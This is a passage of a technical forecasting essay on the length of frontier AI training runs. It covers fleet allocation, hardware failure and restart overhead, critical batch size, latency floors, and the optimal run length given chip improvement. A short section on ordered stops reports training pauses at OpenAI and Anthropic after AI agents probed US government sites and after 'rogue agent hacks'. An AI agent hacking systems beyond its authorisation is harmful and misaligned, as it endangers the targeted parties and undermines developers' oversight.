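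Giving the run the whole fleet would mean shutting down the service for 18 days. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter article on the company's stock-market filing. At about $127 million a day, a company of that size would lose about $2.3 billion in sales over the 18 days, five times the cost of the run. Many customers would also move to a rival and stay there. A developer with few customers, or a government project with none, would face little or none of this loss.

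The location of the chips may rule out the fastest options. If only 40% of the fleet were at one site, as at Anthropic, a run there would take 44 days. The developer would have to join all its sites to finish in about 18 days, or 18 to 21 with losses like INTELLECT-1's. Renting a site the size of Colossus 1 could be easier. The run would take 29 days there, without taking chips from the developer's own researchers or customers.

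### How much shorter a run could be without new chips

A run's length depends heavily on how a developer divides its chips. In the example, moving from 10% to 30% of the fleet cuts the length by two thirds with no new hardware. Real developers may have less room to shorten runs this way, because training GPT-4.5 already took a fifth to a half of OpenAI's chips. The 30% row is therefore probably closer to normal practice for a flagship model than the 10% row. From there, giving the run all the R&D chips would shorten it by about 40%, from 59 days to 35. To shorten it further, the developer would have to rent chips or use some that serve customers. It might accept those costs if it thought a few weeks' lead over a rival was worth billions of dollars.

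As a developer's fleet grows, shortening a run takes a smaller share of its chips. On the fleet OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the run in the example would take about 50 days with 10% of the chips and 17 days with 30%. Developers have usually used extra chips to train larger models, which is one reason the largest runs stayed near 90 days while clusters grew. A developer that kept the training compute for its next model at 3 × 10^26 FLOP could use the extra chips to finish sooner instead.

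## Adding the time lost to failures and restarts

The estimate of 18 days for 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 500,000 H100s assumed that no chips would fail. Breakdowns and other problems with Meta's chips stopped the training of Llama 3.1 405B about once per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run on 500,000 chips would stop about every six minutes. The share of time spent on useful training depends on how often a run stops and how much time it loses at each stop.

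### Why one broken chip stops the run

A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so developers spread its parameters over many. When a chip breaks, the run loses part of the model, and the other chips can't finish the step without it.

Replacing the broken chip usually means restarting all the others. According to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), the software chips use to exchange results normally needs a complete list of participants when it starts. Every chip, including the thousands that still work, therefore has to stop, reconnect and load the last checkpoint.

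Saving checkpoints takes time too, even if nothing breaks. After a failure, the run loses more time restarting and repeating the work done since the last checkpoint.

### How often runs stop

OPT-175B, a language model Meta trained in 2021 on about 1,000 chips, is an early example of how much time a run could lose. Meta's public logbook shows that the job was running only about 59% of the time.

For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days. It had planned 47 of them, for example to update firmware. Of the other 419, faulty GPUs (chips such as the H100) caused 148, GPU memory failures caused 72, software bugs caused 54, and problems with network switches or cables caused 35. Automated systems dealt with almost all of these, and staff had to do significant work by hand only three times.

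The 419 unexpected interruptions came 3.1 hours apart on average. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's figure as a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. But that is the average for all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones, and about a fifth of the unexpected ones were unrelated to hardware.

The most detailed study covers two of Meta's research clusters over 11 months. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analysed 4 million jobs and found 6.50 failures per 1,000 machine-days on one cluster and 2.34 on the other. Each machine held eight chips. Converting all these figures to chip-hours makes them easier to compare:

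| Run or cluster | Chips | Chip-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 51,000 |
| Meta, first research cluster | 16,000 | 30,000 |
| Meta, second research cluster | 8,000 | 82,000 |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | 135,000 |
| ByteDance, one-month run | 9,600 | 75,000 |
| Meta, 2026 report, smaller job | 32,000 | 83,000 |
| Meta, 2026 report, larger cluster | 100,000 | 30,000 |

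*These are rough conversions from published counts and rates, assuming eight chips per machine. They leave out planned stops.*

The highest rate is more than four times the lowest. ByteDance's figures may be too favorable because they include only the incidents that its recovery system resolved.

The last two rows come from the same paper. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 machines per day on the job with about 32,000 chips. At that rate, a job on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every 50 minutes, but they report an interruption every 18 minutes at that size. The larger cluster may have had extra ways to fail because it was spread over several buildings, or it may have been newer and had more early faults. In either case, a forecaster who applies the rate from a smaller cluster to a larger one could badly underestimate the failures.

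Failure rates also change over time. On Meta's first research cluster, Kokolis and colleagues found that the monthly average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 machine-days. A driver bug caused many of the failures in late 2023, and a few machines with bad network links caused a spike in 2024. Some machines failed repeatedly, but standard checks didn't find the fault. These "lemons" were only 1.2% of the first cluster, but removing them from both clusters cut the share of large jobs that failed from 14% to 4%.

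Experienced developers now lose much less time than Meta did with OPT-175B. Meta kept the share of useful time above 90% for Llama 3.1 405B and between 95% and 97% on the 32,000-chip job. ByteDance reached up to 97% on 9,600 chips. Google reported that faster recovery raised the share from 85% to 97% on its largest Gemini training job. But Reflection managed only 77% for Beam, despite using a smaller cluster of 6,144 chips. About 8 percentage points of Beam's 23-point loss came from using the cluster for other purposes, which leaves about 15.

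### The cost of saving and repeating work

A formula in Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives the share of time a run loses to saving checkpoints and repeating work:

**L(t) = c/t + gλt/2**

Here t is the time between checkpoints, c is the time it takes to save one, g is the number of chips, and λ is the failure rate per chip.

The first term is the time lost to saving checkpoints. For example, a run that stops for 5 seconds every 10 minutes loses about 0.8% of its time. The second term is the time lost to repeating work after failures. The whole cluster has gλ failures per hour, and each is equally likely to come at any point between two checkpoints, so a failure destroys on average half an interval of work, or t/2.

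Saving more often raises the first cost and lowers the second. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero:

**−c/t² + gλ/2 = 0, so t = √(2c/(gλ))**

At this interval the two losses are equal and add up to √(2cgλ), so quadrupling the number of chips doubles the share of time lost. Epoch AI derived this formula and then found that Young had published an equivalent one in 1974.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a checkpoint holds each parameter and two running averages that the training method uses to update it. At four bytes per number, that is 4,860 gigabytes. Meta's storage could take in about 2,000 gigabytes per second, so c is 2.43 seconds. With 16,384 chips and one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, the cluster has 0.328 failures per hour. The best interval between checkpoints is then 0.064 hours, or just under 4 minutes, and the loss is 2.1%, split evenly between saving checkpoints and repeating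 work.

Developers can reduce even this small loss. ByteDance's system copies the training state to ordinary computer memory while the chips keep training. Wan and colleagues report that it can save after every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%. A failure then erases little more than one step of work.

### The missing restart time

Epoch AI mentions recovery as a third cost but leaves it out of the formula. If each restart takes r hours, a run loses a further fraction **rgλ** of its time. In a note to the same article, Epoch AI estimates r at about 5 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B, the time Meta's storage would need to send the checkpoint to all 128 groups of chips that each held a copy of the model. Detecting the fault and finding a new machine would add to that time.

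Unlike the first two costs, this one grows in direct proportion to the number of chips:

| Chips | Time between failures | Saving and repeated work | 5-minute restarts | 10-second restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 2% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5% | 17% | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 16% | 167% | 6% |

*Share of time lost, with one failure per 50,000 chip-hours and 2.43 seconds to save a checkpoint.*

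The simple sum gives an impossible loss of 167% because it counts a full restart for every failure, even one that happens during another restart. If failures come at random and each one makes the restart begin again, the chips are running for a share e^(−rgλ) of the time. On a million chips with 5-minute restarts, this is 19%, before counting the time to save and repeat work. The run would still progress, but it would take more than five times as long as one without failures.

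With 5-minute restarts, the formula gives a total loss of about 5% for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's "higher than 90%" is consistent with that, but also with a loss of almost 10%. If the loss was close to 10%, the 466 interruptions took an average of about 13 minutes each, on top of the repeated work.

Kokolis and colleagues do include restart time in their formula, and they found that its predictions agreed fairly well with estimates for real jobs. But they had no reliable measurements of saving or restart times, so they assumed 5 minutes for each in both the predictions and the estimates. The comparison therefore mostly tests the failure rates.

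Salpekar and colleagues measured restarts directly, on up to 98,000 chips. At that size, a restart took up to 10 minutes even with spare machines ready. If the run stops for 10 minutes out of every 18, only 44% of the time is useful, which they call unacceptable. If failures come at random and sometimes overlap with a restart, the useful share rises only to about 57%. At the lower failure rate of their 32,000-chip job, with the same restart time, 80% of the time would be useful.

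### Recovering from memory and using spare machines

Epoch AI concludes that hardware failures will not limit the size of training runs, but this depends on fast restarts. By its figures, saving a checkpoint to storage would take as long as the average time between failures only on a cluster of about 70 million chips. But a 5-minute restart would take that long on a cluster of 600,000 chips, and a 10-second restart would on one of 18 million.

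Epoch AI proposes to speed up recovery by keeping checkpoints in the memory of other chips. Each chip would send its 4 gigabytes of training state to four others, which takes about a third of a second. After a failure, a replacement chip would read the state from one of those four, so the run wouldn't have to wait for storage. Losing all the copies at once is very unlikely if failures are independent, but a power cut or a fire could destroy them together, so the developer would still need occasional checkpoints in storage.

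The replacement also has to be ready in advance, because setting up a new machine can take hours. In a cluster of a million chips, about 20 machines would fail per hour. If each took a day to replace, 480 spares would be enough, or about 0.4% of the cluster. ByteDance already keeps four spares ready for a job on 1,024 machines, and its failure records suggest that four will cover 99% of cases.

Copies in memory and spare machines still leave other delays. On 98,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues needed about 200 seconds to reconnect them, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000. The first step after a restart took about another 200 seconds, while a normal step takes 20. Together these delays come to more than six minutes. The timings are rough because Meta couldn't spare the chips to repeat the tests, but they are far above 10 seconds. A run on a million chips would have to recover within 18 seconds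 to keep restart losses below 10%.

### Letting the other chips carry on

Meta's solution was to stop restarting the whole cluster. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 chips into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the other 11 keep training with slightly less data per step. The restarted group then copies the current state from a healthy one. For one step it adds nothing to the pooled result but receives the same update as the others, so all 12 have the same parameters again.

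According to the paper, this cuts the time when all the chips are idle from 10 minutes per failure to 3. In every 18 minutes, the run then spends 8 minutes at full speed, 7 at eleven-twelfths speed and 3 stopped, which gives a useful time share of 80%.

The 80% figure seems to depend on improvements that Meta had not yet tested at full scale. In the test, the chips sat idle for about 3 minutes when a group dropped out and for about 100 seconds when it came back. With those delays, the share is about 72%. The engineers traced half of the first delay to a bug and to a system that smooths out power use. They fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the delay caused by the power system.

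Training with a changing number of groups could also make the model worse. To check, Meta trained models with 3 billion active parameters on 256 chips and repeatedly removed groups. The models' progress fluctuated but ended up about the same as without failures. That is encouraging, though the model in the full-size test had several trillion parameters.

Even this system would be too slow for a million chips. At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, a failure would occur about every 3 minutes, and each one would stop the cluster for 3 minutes. Other designs may do better. *SPARe* (2026) combines checkpoints with chips that do some of each other's work, and it reports training times 40% to 50% shorter than with two older methods on a simulated cluster of 600,000 H100s.

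There is little direct evidence on which recovery method works best. *FailBench* (2026) found no published study that compared recovery methods on the same cluster across different ways of dividing up the training, and its own tests used eight chips. Epoch AI's conclusion may well be right, since engineers know where much of the delay comes from. But it is a prediction about engineering that developers have not yet publicly demonstrated, and the largest published test used about 100,000 chips.

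### What failures add to a run's length

The effect on run length is easiest to see for the run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The last column uses the failure rate and restart time that Meta found at about 100,000 chips:

| Chips | No failures | 10-second restarts | 5-minute restarts | 10-minute restarts, more failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 176 days | 183 | 198 | 243 |
| 150,000 | 59 days | 63 | 80 | 147 |
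| 250,000 | 35 days | 39 | 58 | 158 |
| 500,000 | 18 days | 20 | 46 | 332 |

*The middle columns assume one failure per 50,000 chip-hours and the last column one per 30,000. All assume random failures and 2.43 seconds to save a checkpoint.*

In the last column, going from 150,000 chips to 250,000 makes the run longer. If every failure restarts all the chips, progress is roughly proportional to g × e^(−rgλ), where g is the number of chips, r is the restart time and λ is the failure rate per chip. Progress peaks when the average time between failures equals the restart time. Beyond that point, the restarts caused by each extra chip waste more computing than the chip adds. The peak is at about 600,000 chips with 5-minute restarts and about 180,000 with Meta's figures. It would be at fewer chips if restarts took longer on larger clusters, as they did at Meta.

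This sets a minimum length for a run, and that minimum depends on the method of recovery. Faster restarts reduce it, and letting the other groups of chips keep training when one fails reduces it further. Developers therefore have a good reason to work on recovery before they build larger clusters.

For a forecast, it seems reasonable to assume that about 95% of the time is useful when an experienced developer trains on up to about 30,000 chips. The share may be closer to Beam's 77% for a developer's first large run. On 100,000 chips or more, it could range from 45% to well above 80%, depending on how the run recovers from failures.

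### Slow machines, hangs and wrong answers

The formula treats each chip as either working or visibly failed, but some chips slow down and hold up the rest. Heat can also slow chips. While training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta saw speed vary by 1% to 2% over the day because the chips ran hotter around noon. Slow chips lower utilisation without stopping the run, so a forecast that uses measured average utilisation already includes their effect.

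A run can also hang, meaning it stops making progress without any error message. Hangs made up about 10% of the incidents Wan and colleagues recorded over three months across all of ByteDance's language-model training jobs. Standard software may wait 30 minutes or more before it reports a hang, and engineers needed over an hour and a half to find the cause of one. ByteDance now compares what the processes on different machines are doing and removes the whole group of machines that contains the outliers. This removes several healthy machines too, but it wastes less computing time than leaving thousands of chips idle during a search.

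Silent data corruption is even harder to find. A faulty chip gives wrong results without reporting an error, and because the chips pool their results at each step, the mistake can spread to the whole model. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped to enormous values. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corruption and other numerical errors to seven machines, but each investigation took several hours to several days. At ByteDance, Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of such faults.

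When other checks don't find the faulty machine, ByteDance reruns part of the training on small groups of machines. It groups the machines in two ways, like the rows and columns of a grid, and the faulty machine is the one in both the failing row and the failing column. The developer may also have to discard checkpoints saved before anyone noticed the problem, since they could contain corrupted values. The run can then lose much more time than the few minutes of repeated work that the formula allows for.

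The evidence on how much silent corruption matters is mixed. Kokolis and colleagues say it rarely led users of their research clusters to complain. But those clusters mostly ran smaller jobs, and users may not have noticed the corruption.

### Unstable training and changes to the code

Training can also go wrong when the hardware is working. The model's error can suddenly spike, and if it doesn't come back down, the developer may return to an earlier checkpoint, then skip some data or change the settings. The amount of work lost depends on how far back the developer goes, which is hard to predict from the number of chips. Meta saw few such spikes with Llama 3.1 405B and never had to intervene, so a stable run may lose no time this way.

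Developers also keep changing the software during a run. Restarts to change code or data made up 17% of the incidents at ByteDance, and in one job on 1,000 chips, engineers and failures together caused 28 starts in ten days. New code can introduce bugs, and on ByteDance's largest jobs, reverting to an older version fixed about 9% of failures.

Many of these stops are worth the time. ByteDance's improvements raised one of its two large runs to 1.25 times its initial speed and the other to 1.58 times. Installing an update took about a minute, because the system kept the machines in place and saved less urgent updates for the next failure. A forecast based only on the first week's speed would have overestimated the length of both runs.

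### Stops ordered for safety or security

A developer may also halt training because it no longer trusts its safeguards. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026. OpenAI said that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

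*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes an earlier pause, in which the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it was published. Anthropic also temporarily paused some of its advanced training, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

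A two-week stop would add 24% to a 59-day run and almost 80% to an 18-day run. More chips would not shorten the stop, so forecasters should estimate ordered stops separately, in days. The new safeguards can also slow training after it resumes. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the model activity being monitored. If the monitoring has to share a fixed number of chips with training, reinforcement learning will take longer even when nobody orders a stop.

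## Checking how far more chips can shorten a run

Even with unlimited chips that never failed, a developer couldn't finish a training run at once, because the steps have to run one after another. So there is a floor:

**minimum run length = number of steps × shortest possible step time**

The number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size. For example, 20 trillion tokens at 32 million tokens per step make 625,000 steps, which take about 22 days at 3 seconds each. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, that pace requires about 16,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. A developer can finish sooner by using larger batches, faster steps or less data, but each of these eventually stops helping.

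### Why larger batches stop helping

A batch is a sample of the data, so the direction it gives for changing the parameters (the gradient) is an estimate. With small batches, the estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch size makes each step about twice as useful. The model then needs about half as many steps and the same total data. Once a batch is so large that another random batch would give almost the same gradient, doubling it doubles the work per step for almost no benefit.

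The critical batch size marks the change from one situation to the other. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed a formula for it. If S is the number of steps a model needs to reach a given level of performance, and D is the amount of data it needs, then:

**(S/S_min − 1) × (D/D_min − 1) = 1**

S_min is the number of steps with enormous batches, and D_min is the amount of data with tiny ones. The critical batch size, B_crit, is D_min/S_min. Since D is the batch size B times S, it follows that:

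**D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)**

**S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)**

At the critical batch size, a run uses twice the minimum data and takes twice the minimum number of steps. At nine times that size, it uses ten times the minimum data and still takes 11% more steps than the minimum.

McCandlish and colleagues checked this on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and video games. The largest useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of images for ImageNet, a standard image collection, to millions of game moments for Dota 2. The researchers could predict the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten from the "gradient noise scale", which measures how much the gradient varies between examples relative to its average. The noise scale rose as the model's loss (its error) fell during training.

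### How the critical batch size grows

For language models, the amount of data seems to matter most. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the steps each needed to reach a target loss. They set the critical batch size at the point where a run needs 20% more data than it would with small batches, a stricter standard than McCandlish's doubling. With the data fixed, larger models had almost the same critical batch size. With the model fixed, more data raised it:

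**critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens**

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) sets batch sizes with this formula, minus a 20% safety margin. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the constant as 17.75. For 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 41 million tokens per batch with the original constant and 32 million with Epoch AI's.

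Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found nearly the same exponent, 0.462, with a different method. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against data and used it to estimate how much data a model needed to reach a chosen loss. They found that loss alone predicted the critical batch size poorly, because models with the same loss could have different critical batch sizes if they had been trained on different amounts of data.

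If the batch size grows as D^0.47, the number of steps grows as D^0.53. Doubling the data therefore makes the run only about 44% longer at a given step time, if the developer has enough chips for the larger batches.

This formula is extrapolated a long way, since Zhang's largest runs used only about 25 billion tokens. One small check supports it. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports training on 10.4 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.2 million tokens per batch. Raising the batch from 256,000 tokens to 1 million changed the best loss by at most 0.001, and at 2 million the difference was at most 0.004. At a much larger scale, Reflection used roughly 50 million tokens per step for Beam, close to the formula's 44 million.

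In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues found a different pattern within a run. They took saved copies of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued training each for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The largest batch size that kept the loss within 0.01 of that from smaller batches started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens. Using this result, they trained a new 1-billion-parameter model, starting with small batches and doubling the batch size twice. The run took 43% fewer steps and reached a slightly lower loss. They also found that the noise scale underestimated the largest usable batch size by several orders of magnitude, so McCandlish's shortcut seems unreliable for language models even if the formula holds.

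If the useful batch size also levels off at 17 million tokens for large models, the example would need 1.2 million steps and take 41 days at 3 seconds per step. Beam's batches suggest that it doesn't, though Reflection may have accepted wasting some data to train faster.

There is also a problem with McCandlish's formula at the small end. It implies that the smallest batches use data best, while in practice the loss gets worse below some optimal size. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, avoids this with a formula that treats batch size and steps separately:

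**loss = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ**

N is the number of parameters, M is the batch size in tokens, K is the number of steps, and the other letters are constants fitted to training runs. For a fixed amount of data, a larger M means a smaller K, so one batch size gives the lowest loss. If K is fixed, a larger batch doesn't change the last term, so this formula also has a minimum number of steps.

Extrapolating the various results to 20 trillion tokens gives very different batches:

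| Source | What the batch size represents | Tokens per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues | Lowest loss for the data | 8 million |
| Merrill and colleagues | Almost no harm late in training | 17 million |
| Schaipp | Lowest loss for the data | 23 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20% more data needed | 41 million |
| DeepSeek's earlier formula, as Schaipp restates it | Lowest loss for the data | 122 million |

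*The first row assumes 2,048 tokens per sequence. Merrill's figure is the measured plateau, not an extrapolation.*

Some of the spread comes from the definitions. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) points out that researchers often find the critical batch size by looking for a bend in a plot, which can mislead. But the three formulas for the batch size that gives the lowest loss also differ by a factor of about 15, so the right batch size for a frontier run is still very uncertain.

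### Doubling the batch in the example

Zhang's 20% standard corresponds to a fifth of McCandlish's critical batch size, so 41 million tokens on the first measure is about 200 million on the second. The formula then shows what larger batches would do to the 22-day run, if each step still took 3 seconds:

| Tokens per batch | Data needed | Steps | Run length | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 million | 20 trillion | 625,000 | 22 days | 16,000 |
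| 64 million | 23 trillion | 356,000 | 12 days | 32,000 |
| 128 million | 28 trillion | 221,000 | 8 days | 65,000 |
| 256 million | 39 trillion | 154,000 | 5 days | 130,000 |
| 512 million | 61 trillion | 120,000 | 4 days | 260,000 |
| No limit | No limit | 86,000 | 3 days | No limit |

The first doubling saves more than nine days, and the fourth saves about one. The last finite row also uses three times as much computation as the first. I expect a developer in a hurry to stop at around 128 million, where the run takes a little over a third as long and uses 40% more computation.

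### Better optimisers and sparse models

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects how large a batch can be. The usual choice, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon and SOAP also use the relationships between parameters in the same matrix. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared the three at Nvidia on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Muon and SOAP still used data efficiently with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW became less efficient. The training sets had 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, for which Zhang's formula gives batch sizes of only 10 million and 17 million tokens.

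This is partly because the largest models in the tests were sparse, meaning each token passes through only a few of the model's "experts". If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, each expert processes on average about 3% of the batch, or about 3 million tokens out of 100 million. The parts of the model that process every token still handle the full batch, and the optimiser matters more for them. With batches of 100 million tokens and no extra data, the example run would take 200,000 steps, or seven days.

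Other training methods might benefit from even larger batches. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) tested the Gauss-Newton method, which uses information about how the gradient changes. The method kept improving with larger batches up to 40 million tokens, and with batches of 120 million it reached a loss of 3.45 in only 20 steps. Calculating this information can take much longer than an ordinary step, so the training wasn't necessarily fast.

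Developers also have to find new settings when they change the batch size. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) reports that, in a search of more than 200 rules for adjusting the settings of a Muon-AdamW combination, the best rule depended on the training setup. A developer who switches to very large batches without testing could lose more time than the larger batches save.

### What limits the time per step

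A language model's layers have to run in sequence because each one needs the previous layer's output. The forward pass goes through them in order, and the backward pass goes through them in reverse. But during training, the model can process all the tokens in a text at the same time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of a 96-layer model, which processes 32,768 tokens in 96 consecutive operations but needs more than 3 million to generate the same text one token at a time. Pretraining steps can therefore be very short, while reinforcement learning has to wait for the model to generate text.

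Developers have four main ways to divide a step among chips:

- **Data parallelism** gives the chips different parts of the batch. They must combine their gradients before each update.
- **Tensor parallelism** splits the matrices inside each layer. The chips must exchange results after almost every multiplication.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives the chips different layers, so each group passes its results to the next.
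- **Expert parallelism** puts a sparse model's experts on different chips and sends each token to the right ones.

Combining these methods usually requires less communication than relying on one. For example, Falcon-180B's developers split its training 64 ways by data, 8 ways by layers and 8 ways within layers, using 4,096 chips in total.

But smaller shares leave each chip with less arithmetic for every number it has to move. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. In 8-bit arithmetic, the matrices it multiplies need to be at least about 900 numbers wide, or its arithmetic units will sit idle until data arrives from memory. The network between chips causes a similar problem.

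Pipelining also makes chips wait. If a batch goes through 8 groups of layers in 32 pieces, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for 7/39 of the time, or about 18%. Better schedules can remove this delay, but they still require splitting the batch into many small pieces, which makes the memory problem worse.

### The limits for a three-month run

In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) combined these constraints in a mathematical model. They treated a language model as a stack of simple blocks with two matrix multiplications each, because matrix multiplications make up most of the work. They then used a program to search for the fastest way to divide the training among chips. They assumed that chips never fail and that the model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of compute.

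With H100s and a three-month limit, they found that utilisation starts to fall noticeably once a run reaches about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Beyond this point, adding chips still shortens a run, but less than proportionally. By their rough rule, eight times as many chips would make a run only four to five times faster.

At about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, extra chips stop helping altogether because of latency, the minimum delay before an operation or message can finish. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, even a tiny matrix multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds. Communication adds a similar delay, so they used 9 microseconds. Each block needs two multiplications in each direction, which gives:

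**shortest step = 4 × number of blocks × latency**

With 100 blocks, that is 3.6 milliseconds. The 625,000 steps in the example would then take 38 minutes, though at extremely poor utilisation.

A more useful floor is the shortest step that keeps the chips reasonably busy, which the paper's figures imply. At 2 × 10^28 FLOP, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 13 trillion parameters and 260 trillion tokens. With 4 million tokens per batch, the value the paper usually uses in its simple formulas, the run takes 65 million steps. Completing them in three months allows 0.12 seconds per step. In those formulas, the shortest step time depends on the hardware and the number of layers, but not on the size of the model or the batch, because a bigger model or batch provides work for more chips.

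In the example, doubling the number of chips would therefore halve the step time from 3 seconds to 1.5 and cut the run from 22 days to 11. Each further doubling would nearly halve the run again until steps took about 0.12 seconds, when the run would last 21 hours and use about 400,000 H100s. The authors consider their thresholds accurate only to within a factor of 10 to 100. Because the threshold varies with the inverse square of the step time, the 0.12 seconds could be wrong by a factor of three to ten. If the steps took ten times as long, or 1.2 seconds, the run would last about nine days.

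### What would move these limits

The assumption about batch size has the largest effect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph tied the critical batch size to loss, reasoning that a better model needs more examples to reveal its remaining mistakes. In their baseline it grows only with the sixth root of training compute. Zhang's results appeared a few days before their paper and imply faster growth. Epoch AI reran the model with them, and the threshold rose 150 times:

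| Assumption | Where utilisation starts to fall in a three-month run |
|---|---|
| Baseline with H100s | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| All latencies ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Nvidia's fastest links between all chips | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Both hardware changes | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Batches that grow as Zhang found | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Batches that grow as DeepSeek found | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |

The hardware changes may be hard to achieve. Epoch AI notes that since 2017, latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of chip performance. Nvidia's results with Muon and SOAP make the larger batches look more plausible, although those models were much smaller than the hypothetical ones in the table.

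A developer could also use fewer, wider layers. This would shorten the chain of operations in each step, but there is little good research on how much it would harm the model.

The remaining option is to use less data. Halving the data in the example would cut the run to 11 days with the same batch size. The critical batch size would also fall by about 28%, and if the developer reduced the batch to match, the run would take 15 days. The model would be worse unless the developer improved the data or added parameters. Bergsma and colleagues found that larger models can reach the same loss in fewer steps and on less data, so a larger model would be the fastest choice if chips were unlimited. But when larger models make each step slower, smaller models trained on more data can finish sooner.

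### Were past runs close to the floor?

Past runs lasted much longer than these limits required. In the simple formulas, the compute a run can use efficiently grows with the square of its length, so the shortest efficient length grows with the square root of the compute. Applied to three well-known runs, this gives:

| Run | Training compute | Actual length | Shortest efficient length | Latency limit |
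|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 95 days | 3 days | 2 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 89 days | 4 days | 3 hours |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 90 days | 12 days | 9 hours |

*The last two columns assume H100s, 100 layers, 4 million tokens per batch and 20 tokens per parameter.*

The actual runs were about 8 to 33 times longer than the shortest efficient length. The comparison is more direct for Beam because its number of steps is known. At 0.12 seconds each, its 473,000 steps would take 16 hours, but the run took 22 days. For Falcon-180B, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a single matrix multiplication took about a millisecond, more than 100 times their latency figure.

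Grok 3 is the least certain case. If the threshold is 100 times too high, its shortest efficient length would be about 120 days, longer than the run itself. But 4 million tokens is a small batch by 2026 standards. A batch of 32 million would make every efficient length in the table eight times shorter, reducing Grok 3's to a day and a half. So the usual three months is probably weak evidence of how short a run could technically be, even for the largest of these runs.

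Developers would run into other limits first. On the table's assumptions, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP could finish in about 11 days, but at 40% utilisation that would require about 800,000 H100s, half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. On a cluster that large, restarts after failures could also take more time than the extra chips save.

The technical floor will matter more if training runs keep growing, because ten times the compute makes the shortest efficient run about three times longer. In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the largest runs to reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in about three years. In 2025 Grok 3 was still almost 60 times smaller than that. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates that the data centre campuses companies have discussed for 2030 could power runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. At that size, a developer using H100s would have trouble finishing efficiently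 in three months with the baseline batches, but not with batches as large as Zhang's results allow.

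## Finding the longest run that is worth doing

Training runs are only worth doing up to a certain length, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. Sevilla and colleagues calculated that length.

### Waiting for better chips

Suppose a developer wants to finish a model by a deadline, T, and has a fixed sum to spend on chips. It buys them at time S and trains until the deadline. The later it buys, the better the price-performance, meaning the computing speed it gets per dollar of hardware. If price-performance grows exponentially at a rate g, then:

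**H(S) = H₀ × e^(gS)**

By the deadline, each dollar has paid for this much computation:

**F(S) = H(S) × (T − S)**

Waiting increases H(S) but leaves less time to train. The total is largest where its derivative is zero:

**H(S) × [g × (T − S) − 1] = 0, so T − S = 1/g**

The best length is therefore 1/g, whatever the budget or the deadline. Sevilla and colleagues used a growth rate of 0.281 a year, at which price-performance doubles about every two and a half years. This gives a length of 3.6 years.

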